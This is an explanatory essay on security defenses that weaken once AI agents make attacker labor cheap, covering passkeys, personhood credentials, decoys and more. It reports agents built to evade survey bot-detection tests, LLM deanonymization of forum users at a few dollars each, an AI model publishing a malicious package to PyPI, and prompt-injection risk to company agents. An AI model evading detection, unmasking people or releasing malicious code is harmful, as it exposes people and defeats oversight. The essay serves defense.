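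Some of those failures probably came from real people who pasted in text or looked up answers. A preprint funded by Prolific found less AI text, flagging fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The lead researcher suspected old-fashioned scripted bots, because the flagged answers were poor and AI chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure. Westwood objected that outsiders can't check Prolific's detection tool. Earlier research described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* found that many apparent bots were people abroad who knew little English and were answering for the money.

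Some platforms clearly have a lot of bad data, but it is uncertain how much of it comes from AI. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) describes the people who use agents to take surveys as participants trying to earn a few dollars.

Cost still matters for those people. Zhang and colleagues had independent experts design agents to avoid detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers knew nothing about the survey, but never caught a seventh, whose designer knew every test. That agent took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run but earned only $1.

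The researchers concluded that such an agent was too expensive to make money from surveys. But someone who wants to change a poll doesn't need to make money. At $6.23 each, the 52 answers in Westwood's most demanding case would cost about $324. The main obstacles would be getting enough accounts into the sample and passing tests the attacker hasn't seen. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing their tests, which is a kind of moving-target defense.

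### Help desks and identity checks

An employee who forgets a password may have to phone a help desk and give details such as a date of birth or a manager's name. This check keeps out strangers only if the details are hard to find. An attacker with unlimited free labor could find almost any detail that exists in a public record or an old photograph.

AI has made much of that research cheap. Heiding and colleagues built a tool that gathered information about people's projects and coworkers from public pages, and its profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. Carlini and colleagues gave models 540 photos that one of the researchers had taken in a year, and the models recovered relatives' names, birth dates, addresses and professions from scanned documents among the photos. Neither group tested such facts on a help desk, so their results don't show how often an impostor would succeed.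 But if an impostor can find an answer for a few cents, a correct answer gives a help desk little assurance about who is calling.

A video call used to be better evidence of identity, because imitating someone's face was difficult. At least three-quarters of the 34 insiders in the study by Gressel and colleagues described AI-generated faces or voices as routine, including short video calls in which software replaced the scammer's face. This is evidence that criminals use the technology, but the calls were meant to reassure victims who were already attached to the person they thought they were seeing. A bank employee looking for signs of a fake may be harder to convince.

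The wholesaler's help desk could hang up and call the employee back on the number in its records, or ask the employee's manager to confirm the request in person. An impostor would then need the employee's phone or the manager's cooperation, and couldn't get either through research alone.

### Practical obscurity

Public information can still be hard to find. In the 1989 case *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, journalists had asked the FBI for its record of one man's arrests and convictions. Much of that information was open to anyone who searched the right courthouses and police stations, but the US Supreme Court ruled that the FBI did not have to release its compiled version. The Court reasoned that people have a privacy interest in the "practical obscurity" of scattered records, and that compiling the records into a single file removes that obscurity.

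The ruling limits what the government has to hand over, but it doesn't stop anyone else from gathering the same facts. The protection that practical obscurity gives against a determined stranger therefore depends on how much work it takes to gather them.

Many people who write online under a pseudonym rely on the effort it would take to identify them, often without thinking about it. Their posts may mention a city, a former employer and a hobby, which a patient investigator could use to work out who they are. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) tested whether AI could do this cheaply. The researchers took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and gave an AI agent with web search a description of each person.

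The agent correctly identified 226 of the profiles, misidentified 25, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. It cost $1 to $4 per profile, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. The researchers estimate that a human investigator could need hours for the same work.

They also tested a system that matches accounts in large collections, and compared it with an older matching method that uses no language model. Precision here is the share of the system's answers that were right.

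| Test | People correctly matched | Older method | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent searching the web for 338 Hacker News users | 67% | not tested | 90% |
| 987 LinkedIn profiles, about 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 45.1% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 9,781 Reddit users, matched by the films they discussed | 2.8% | 0% | 99% |

People who wrote more were much easier to match. In the Reddit test, at 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

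These tests were easier than most real cases, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. People who link their forum account to their professional profile are not trying very hard to hide. In the matching tests, every person also had a true match somewhere in the collection. In practice, a pseudonymous writer may not be in it at all, and then any match is wrong. The researchers give a formula for this, which in simpler notation is

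precision = m·t / (m·t + m·w + (1 − m)·f)

- m is the share of accounts whose owner is in the collection.
- t is the share of those accounts that the system matches correctly.
- w is the share of those accounts that it matches to the wrong person.
- f is the share of all other accounts that it matches to anybody.

Suppose t is 50% and w and f are both 5% (invented figures). If every owner is in the collection, about 91% of the matches are right. That share falls to 50% if one owner in ten is in the collection, and to about 9% if one in a hundred is.

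An attacker can respond by accepting only the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their system would still identify about 9% of the people who could be found, at 90% precision, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. By their formula, that would require f, the rate of false matches among accounts without a match, to be no higher than about one in a million. They tested only 5,000 such accounts, far too few to measure a rate that low, so this estimate is much weaker than their main results.

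The study measured capability and mostly avoided accounts whose owners were really anonymous. Actual harm would be hard to count, because someone identified by a stalker or an employer may never learn how it happened. A wrong match costs the attacker a few dollars, but an innocent person may be blamed for something a stranger wrote.

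## What can replace attacker labor as a foundation

The wholesaler can no longer rely on odd screens, a CAPTCHA or a question about an employee's birthday to keep thieves out. It could instead use obstacles that remain when labor is free, such as a secret the thief must guess, a deposit or a three-day wait. It could also use cheap labor to defend itself.

| What the defense rests on | Examples | Weakened defense it could stand in for |
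|---|---|---|
| Secrets and keys | Passkeys, signed agents, anonymous tokens | Help-desk questions, CAPTCHAs, the effort of writing a convincing phishing email |
| Missing flaws and permissions | Memory-safe languages, proofs, isolation | Tedious exploitation, closed code, unfamiliar screens |
| Scarce resources | Deposits, genuine devices, proof of personhood | CAPTCHAs and form-filling for new accounts |
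| Time | Waiting periods, transfer limits, second approvals | The days a thief needed to learn a payment system |
| Exposure | Monitoring, decoys | Slow intrusions that gave defenders time to notice |
| Defender labor | Agents that sort alerts and repair software | The delay before attackers could exploit a published fix |

### Passkeys

A passkey replaces a password with two linked keys that the user never sees or types. The user's phone or computer creates the keys, keeps the private one and gives the public one to the website. At each login, the site sends a random number. The user unlocks the device with a fingerprint or PIN, the device signs the number with the private key, and the site checks the signature with the public key. A thief who copies the site's database gets only public keys, which can't be used to log in.

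*State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (Bhardwaj and Sastry, 2026) explains that the device also ties each passkey to one web address and won't sign for a lookalike. This matters more as personalized phishing takes less work. An email that names the right driver may still fool the wholesaler's clerk, but the clerk has no password to type into the fake page.

In *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) reviewed known attacks on passkeys, which are built on the FIDO2 standard, and tested two themselves. They concluded that passkeys largely resist phishing, as claimed. Attacks on the passkey login itself needed either a compromised device or an attacker within close range. Accounts that still accepted a password were the weak point, because an attacker could target the password instead.

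Most accounts still accept a password. Bhardwaj and Sastry surveyed the 100,000 most popular websites and found that sites with passkeys mostly offered them alongside passwords. Workplaces are similar. *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026), a survey by the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard, reports that about 5 billion passkeys are in use and that 68% of the organizations surveyed had deployed them for staff or were doing so. But employees at 57% of organizations still mainly signed in with a method that phishing can defeat, while those at only 30% mainly used passkeys.

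Of the 945 organizations that had begun rolling out passkeys, 32% reported fewer phishing incidents. That is modest support for passkeys, especially since the survey's sponsor promotes them, but the passwords still in use may partly explain the result. Passkeys do seem convenient. The FIDO Alliance reported that 93% of passkey sign-ins succeeded at several early adopters, compared with 63% for other methods, and that help-desk incidents about logging in fell by 81%.

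Old software was the most common obstacle to adoption, cited by 38% of organizations. The wholesaler's 1990s program can't accept a passkey, but the company could put it behind a gateway that can. The company would also need a safe way to help an employee who loses a phone. If the help desk restores access to anyone who knows a manager's name, a thief can bypass the passkey by calling the help desk. Registering a second device avoids this problem and costs little.

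Many passkeys sync through an account with Apple, Google or another provider, so their safety depends partly on that account. A hardware-bound passkey stays on one device, such as a security key. This makes it harder to steal remotely, but a company that uses security keys has to buy them and replace lost ones. Yubico, which makes such keys, says on its *PQC Beta Program* page that OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for members of its Trusted Access for Cyber program.

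### Signed agents and anonymous tokens

The same kind of signature can identify a customer's agent. Under a proposal called Web Bot Auth, a company that runs agents publishes a public key at a known web address. Its agents sign each request, and the signature covers the site's address and an expiry time. The site looks up the key and checks the signature, so another program can't impersonate that company's agent. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in roughly this way in 2025.

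A signature identifies the operator but doesn't show that the agent will behave well. Criminals can publish keys too, so a signature from an unknown operator is no better than no signature. The wholesaler could let agents from known operators reorder cups, and block any operator whose agents caused trouble. This puts small and new operators at a disadvantage, because sites might admit only agents from a few well-known companies.

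Privacy Pass is for visitors who don't want to identify themselves. An issuer that already has some reason to trust a visitor gives the visitor's device a few single-use tokens, and a website accepts a token in place of a CAPTCHA. The issuer signs each token without seeing it, so it can't later tell which visitor used which token.

One version uses RSA, a widely used signature method. The issuer has public numbers N and e and a private number d, chosen so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives back the original number. (All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by N.) The device picks a token t and a random number r, and the signing takes three steps:

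1. The device sends t · rᵉ, which hides t because r could be almost anything.
2. The issuer raises this to the power d and returns tᵈ · r.
3. The device divides by r and is left with tᵈ, a valid signature on t.

If the issuer gives each device ten anonymous tokens a day, a website can rate-limit visitors without learning who they are. Apple has built a form of this into its devices since 2022. An attacker can't get more tokens by hiring cheap labor, but can get them by buying more devices. The anonymity also makes abuse harder to trace, since a site can't tell whether a thousand tokens came from a thousand customers or from one attacker with many phones.

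### Newly found weaknesses in cryptography

Passkeys, agent signatures and Privacy Pass tokens all depend on public-key cryptography, and current versions mostly use RSA or elliptic-curve methods. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, and they wrote that the public faces no immediate threat.

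The findings don't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. The US National Security Agency had already told operators of the most sensitive government systems to make the same move sooner. Eight large technology companies supported the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

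Which systems are at risk isn't public. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. The Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a common form of RSA. Prince's advice is sensible for planning, but it doesn't show that RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography is broken.

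These discoveries complicate the free-labor test. Nobody can guess a random 128-bit key, but a mathematical discovery can make guessing unnecessary. A 256-bit elliptic-curve key counts as 128 bits of security because the best published attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶. Its estimated strength therefore depends on the attacks found so far, and AI can now supply the skilled labor needed to find better ones.

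Defenders can respond by replacing the algorithm, and they may have time to do so for logins. A login signature only has to resist forgery until the login is over, so a site loses nothing if it switches before an attack becomes practical. But an adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them years later, and the NSA warned that adversaries are already doing this.

The replacement may have weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature method. No production system was affected. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued that now is the best possible time for AI to become good at such work, because the world is choosing new methods and can still drop the bad ones. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant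 encryption*, concludes that readiness depends more on being able to change algorithms quickly than on trusting any one of them.

Thiers (2026), in *Passkeys in the post-quantum era*, notes that moving passkeys to post-quantum cryptography involves certificates, secure channels and the limits of small hardware, as well as a software update. A company that has just bought security keys for everyone may have to buy new ones.

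### Code with fewer flaws

Passkeys don't help if a flaw lets an attacker skip the login. Many serious flaws occur in programs written in C and C++, where a coding mistake can read or overwrite the wrong part of memory. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent nearly all such mistakes, mostly by refusing to compile code that might contain them. Unlike address randomization, this protection doesn't depend on a secret that could leak.

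The best deployment results come from Google's Android. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%. Their yearly number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. Google did this mainly by writing new code in memory-safe languages and leaving most old code alone, because most such flaws appear in new code. The company made other security improvements over the same period, so the languages may not explain the whole decline.

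Moving old code to a safer language such as Rust is harder than writing new code in one. In *Rising From the Ashes*, a review of security ideas that took too much work to use widely, Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026) point out that rewriting a large program by hand takes experts in both languages. Existing automatic translators often fall back on Rust's "unsafe" features, which can preserve the original flaws. The US defense research agency DARPA has a program to automate the translation properly. AI agents seem well suited to this work because they can run the old and new versions and compare the results, but tests on ordinary inputs may miss flaws that appear only with the unusual inputs attackers look for.

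For a machine-checked proof, engineers write an exact description of what a program should do, and a computer checks every step of a proof that the code matches it. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Its proof, finished in 2009, covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years. At that rate, a million-line program would need around 2,300 person-years.

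Agents could greatly reduce the cost of proving that a program matches its description, and a company wouldn't have to trust an agent's proof, because the proof checker would reject a wrong one. Somebody would still have to make sure the description is right. If it allows employees to approve their own payments, a program can match it perfectly and still let a thief take the money. Ciocarlie and colleagues suggest that agents could turn ordinary written policies into precise descriptions for people to review.

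### Isolation and fewer permissions

Isolation limits what an attacker can do with the flaws that remain in a system. DARPA tested this in the 2010s on an unmanned helicopter that ran seL4. Professional attackers started with full control of the section of its computer that handled a camera. They could crash that section but couldn't break out and interfere with the flight. They worked for weeks, so their failure is better evidence of a hard barrier than a record of attackers who gave up early. However, the test covered only one system and used human attackers.

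An ordinary business can get some of the same benefit by removing permissions. Suppose the wholesaler has 40 employees, and each has a 2% chance of losing control of their account in a year (an invented figure). If every account can add a supplier and pay it, the chance that a thief gets at least one such account is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. Limiting that permission to three accounts lowers the chance to 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. The real improvement would be smaller, because a thief who knows which three accounts have the permission will concentrate on them, but the wholesaler can afford to give three people hardware keys and extra training.

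This is cheaper than replacing the old program, and it works even against an agent that understands the screens perfectly. It is inconvenient, though, because clerks have to ask for things they used to do themselves, and in practice companies often abandon it. Ciocarlie and colleagues report that operators switch off ready-made Linux security policies because the policies are either too loose or too complicated to adapt. The researchers think an agent could watch what a program does and write a policy that fits it.

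The same advice applies to a company's own agents. Rescorla writes that nobody knows how to secure them completely, because any outside text they read may change what they do. Current best practice is to assume the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. An agent that reads suppliers' emails for the wholesaler shouldn't also be able to change the suppliers' bank details.

### Deposits and fees

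None of this helps with strangers who want to open an account, since they have no permissions to remove. A website could charge them a fee. In 2023 the social network X tried charging new users in New Zealand and the Philippines $1 a year. A fee still costs attackers money when their labor is free, but honest customers have to pay it too.

A refundable deposit is gentler on them. If the site keeps the deposit when it catches an account breaking the rules, the expected cost of a fake account is

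f · D

where D is the deposit and f is the chance that the site catches the account. With a $20 deposit and a 60% chance, each fake account costs its owner $12 on average, and a thousand cost $12,000. An honest customer who gets the money back after a year loses only the interest, which at 4% is 80 cents.

The deposit becomes a weaker deterrent if agents make fake accounts behave more like real ones, because f, the chance of detection, falls. At 10%, the expected cost of a $20 deposit is only $2. The site will also keep some honest customers' deposits by mistake, and $20 matters much more to some people than to others. A wholesaler that already requires a credit check might lose few customers by requiring a deposit, but a free forum could lose most of its members.

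### Genuine devices

Attestation is a signed statement, usually from hardware or an issuer, that a device or person has a certain property. For example, a chip in a phone can sign a statement that the phone is a genuine model running unmodified software. If a site uses this to limit how many accounts each phone can register, an attacker needs more phones to create more accounts. If a used phone costs $100 and can register one account a month for two years, each account costs about $4. In the UK, a phone number that can receive a verification code costs only 10 cents.

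Attestation shows only that the phone is genuine. An agent may still be tapping the screen, which is fine if the agent is working for a customer but not if it is working for a thief. People with old phones or alternative operating systems may fail the check for no good reason, and the check lets a few manufacturers decide who can use the web. In 2023 Google proposed a similar check for web browsers, called Web Environment Integrity, and dropped it that year after strong criticism on these grounds.

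### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential would let someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing which one. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues set out the idea in the 2024 paper *Personhood credentials*. An issuer, perhaps a government, gives each person at most one credential. The person's device uses it to produce a different pseudonym for every website. A site can therefore tell when two accounts use the same credential, but two sites can't link their records of the same person.

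This could replace the CAPTCHA on a registration page, and it would work better with agents. The wholesaler would only need to know that one real person stood behind the account, whether a person or an agent filled in the form. If the wholesaler banned the account, that person couldn't just open another.

There are four main objections:

- Privacy. A careless design would let the issuer follow people around the web. The proposal's reply is cryptography that keeps the issuer from seeing where anyone uses a credential. That protects people only if the software works as described, and a site can still identify someone by what they write.
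- Exclusion. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Issuers could accept other evidence, such as a visit in person, but every easier route for honest people is also easier to abuse.
- Resale. CoinDesk reported in 2023 that people were selling credentials from World, a project that scans people's irises, for as little as $30.
- Concentration. If most websites accept one issuer, that issuer can shut a person out of much of the internet.

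Resale is probably less damaging than it sounds. An attacker who wants 10,000 accounts on one site would need 10,000 sellers. At $5 each (an invented price, much lower than the one CoinDesk reported), their credentials would cost $50,000, while 10,000 UK accounts with phone checks cost about $1,500 on the earlier assumptions. The attacker would also have to recruit the sellers, which somebody may notice. But years later, a person who sold a credential for $5 could be locked out of a service they need.

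Concentration seems the hardest objection to answer, because a shared issuer recreates a monoculture. A thief who stole the issuer's signing key could create credentials for any number of nonexistent people, and every website that relied on the issuer would accept them. Passkeys have a milder form of this problem. Bhardwaj and Sastry found that many sites support them only by letting users sign in through a company such as Google, so a failure at that company would affect every site that relies on it.

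Adding issuers doesn't automatically make a site safer. If a site accepts credentials from any of ten issuers, one person may be able to collect ten, and an attacker needs to corrupt only the weakest issuer. If each issuer has a 5% chance of a serious failure, the chance that at least one of the ten fails is about 40%, the same as for the ten machines that all trusted each other. A site that required credentials from two separate issuers would be much safer, but it would turn away everyone who could get only one.

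There is also little evidence so far that these proposals work. The phone-verification market suggests that scarce identities can raise the price of a fake account, but nobody has tested a personhood credential at national scale against attackers with modern agents.

### Waiting periods and transfer limits

Cheap labor doesn't shorten a three-day hold on payments to a new supplier, but the hold doesn't use up any of the thief's effort either. An agent can start a thousand payments at once and wait for all of them. The hold protects the wholesaler only if somebody notices the payment in time and can cancel it. If the chance of noticing is d per day, the chance of catching the payment within h days is

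1 − (1 − d)ʰ

If someone has a 30% chance per day of noticing a false payment, a three-day hold catches about 66% of false payments and a seven-day hold about 92%. If nobody checks, the hold catches none.

A transfer limit works in a similar way. If a thief can take at most L dollars a day, and each day's theft has a chance d of being detected, the average total loss is at most L/d. With a $5,000 limit and a 30% chance of detection, that is about $16,700. Without a limit, the thief could empty the account on the first day.

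Delays inconvenience honest customers, so companies try to apply them only where the risk is higher. Since October 2024, UK banks have been allowed to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. An iPhone can require an hour's wait before someone changes the owner's Apple password, but only when the phone is away from familiar places, so a thief will usually face the delay and most owners rarely will.

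Software updates are a harder case. PyPI took less than an hour to remove the malicious program that Claude Mythos 5 had published, so a company that waited a day before installing new packages would have avoided it. The package installer pnpm added a setting for this delay in 2025. But a company that delays every update also delays fixes for known flaws, which attackers can now exploit within a day. It would have to decide quickly which fixes are urgent and genuine, and let those through.

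### Second approvals

*Authentication does not equal authorization* (White, 2026) argues that a passkey confirms who logged in but not what they intended. A thief who takes over a clerk's computer after the clerk has signed in doesn't need to defeat the passkey. A second approval can cover this gap. For example, after the clerk enters a payment, a manager sees the supplier and amount on a separate device and confirms them.

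If each of the two accounts has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year and the thefts are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 0.04%. But the thefts usually are related, because the clerk and the manager share an office and a network, and may receive the same phishing email. If a thief who has the clerk's account also gets the manager's 30% of the time, the chance of losing both is 0.6%, which is still less than a third of the 2% chance of losing one account.

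Approval can become a formality, because a manager who confirms 60 payments a day will stop reading them. An agent can also attach a believable invoice to a false payment. It would be better to ask for approval only when a supplier is new or its bank details have changed, and to have the manager phone the supplier on a number already on file. The wholesaler could start doing this immediately without changing any software. It would take a few minutes per new supplier and occasionally make a payment late.

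### Decoys and the Deception Exchange Rate

A waiting period is more useful when something alerts the defender to the intruder. Ordinary monitoring looks for unusual behavior, but honest employees often behave unusually, so it produces many false alarms. A decoy produces fewer because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch it. The wholesaler could add five fake suppliers to the 15 real ones in its system. An intruder who opened four of the 20 records at random would have about a 72% chance of opening at least one fake. An agent's capacity for labor might even help the defender here, since an agent that reads every record is certain to open a fake, but a careful agent might learn to recognize the fakes first.

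Decoys can also waste an attacker's effort. In *Make the Adversary Spend More*, Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026) propose measuring this with the Deception Exchange Rate, or DER:

DER = Σ wᵢBᵢ / C

- Bᵢ is the effort that attacker i wastes. It combines the time spent in the decoy, the number of commands, the number of return visits and the complexity of any tools the attacker uploads.
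- wᵢ is how much attacker i matters to the defender.
- C is the defender's total cost, including equipment, AI computing, staff time and the risk of running the decoy.

The DER can only rank decoys under the same assumptions. Its terms are all scaled to remove their units, so a DER of 2 doesn't mean that attackers lose $2 for every $1 the defender spends.

Cantelli-Forti and colleagues built a decoy server in which ordinary software answers the common commands and a language model answers the rest. They cut token use per session by 63%, from about 13,100 to 4,900, mainly by calling the model less often and giving it shorter instructions and history. Average response time fell from about 3 seconds to 1.5.

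The study didn't measure the attackers' side, so the effect on the DER is unknown. If attackers wasted the same amount of effort and AI computing were the only cost, the DER would rise by a factor of 2.7. If computing were half of the total cost, the factor would be about 1.5. The DER could even fall if the shorter history made the decoy less convincing and attackers left sooner.

The realism of such decoys is also uncertain. One model gave plausible answers to 97% of commands in a laboratory test but only about 57% inside the actual decoy, partly because it printed its own reasoning on the screen. Fixes raised the rate inside the decoy to about 100%, but that test covered only 13 commands and was graded automatically. No human experts or hostile agents tried to expose the decoy.

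The DER also counts hours and commands, so it doesn't reflect a drop in the price of labor. Ten hours in a decoy cost a criminal $500 if a person does the work at $50 an hour, but $50 if an agent does it at $5 an hour (an invented figure), and the DER is the same in both cases. A decoy meant to waste attackers' time is therefore itself a labor-based defense.

Doubt may be more useful than delay. In the same paper, an attack remains attractive while

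p · q · V − C_A > 0

where p is the attacker's estimate of the chance of reaching the real target, q is how genuine and useful they expect the result to be (from 0 to 1), V is what the target is worth to them, and C_A is the cost of the attack. Suppose V is $5,000, p is 0.3, q is 0.8 and the attack costs $300. The attacker expects to gain $900. If decoys halve both p and q, the expected gain falls to zero, although the attack costs no more than before. But if an agent brings the cost down to $30, the gain is $270 and the attack is worthwhile again.

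Cantelli-Forti and colleagues accept that decoys can't make an attack too expensive for a sufficiently determined attacker. They expect decoys to delay such attackers and give defenders information.

### Cheaper labor for defenders

Defenders have always been short of labor too. Ciocarlie and colleagues reviewed 16 defensive techniques that practical problems have held back, and list excessive human effort as a problem for ten of them. They argue that agents could make many of these techniques feasible.

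Removing unused code is one example. One study of more than 2,000 programs on an ordinary Linux desktop found that they used only about 5% of the standard C library on average. The other 95% does nothing for the program but may contain code an attacker can use. Few companies remove it, because an expert has to work out what each installation needs.

Sorting alerts is another. Even fairly small organizations can get tens of thousands of security alerts a week. If 20,000 alerts take an analyst five minutes each, the company needs about 42 full-time analysts. An agent that costs 5 cents per alert could read them all for $1,000 and pass 1% to people, who would need about 17 hours to review them. (The times and prices are invented.) This would restore some of the protection that companies lose when intrusions take an afternoon instead of two weeks, provided the agent doesn't discard the alert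 that points to a real intrusion.

The review describes what agents might do and includes no experiments or deployments. Its 16 ideas also vary in strength. Using agents to obfuscate code would still be a defense that depends on attacker labor. Agents could make moving-target defense easier to run, but it often adds little security. The stronger ideas permanently remove something, such as an unsafe language or an unnecessary permission, so an attacker's agent can't undo the work by trying harder.

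It is unclear whether attackers or defenders will benefit from AI first. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed an open letter about AI-enabled attacks. The letter described a "defenders' window" in which AI could help fix weaknesses that had built up for years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Several signatories sell this AI. A month earlier, Rescorla judged that the situation favored attackers and might do so for some time. The growing backlog of unfixed flaws supports that view, at least for now.

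The companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare, and Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists hospitals and water treatment plants among those at risk. These places often run old equipment they can't easily switch off for repairs, and many have few security staff. Small businesses are in a similar position and are easy to overlook. The FIDO Alliance's workplace survey covered only organizations with at least 500 employees, and even among those, 35% had trouble getting a budget for passkeys.

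Even with cheap AI agents, somebody still has to choose the work, check the results and take responsibility if a repair stops orders from going out. A large bank has a department for that, while a small wholesaler may have only one person who looks after the computers between other jobs.
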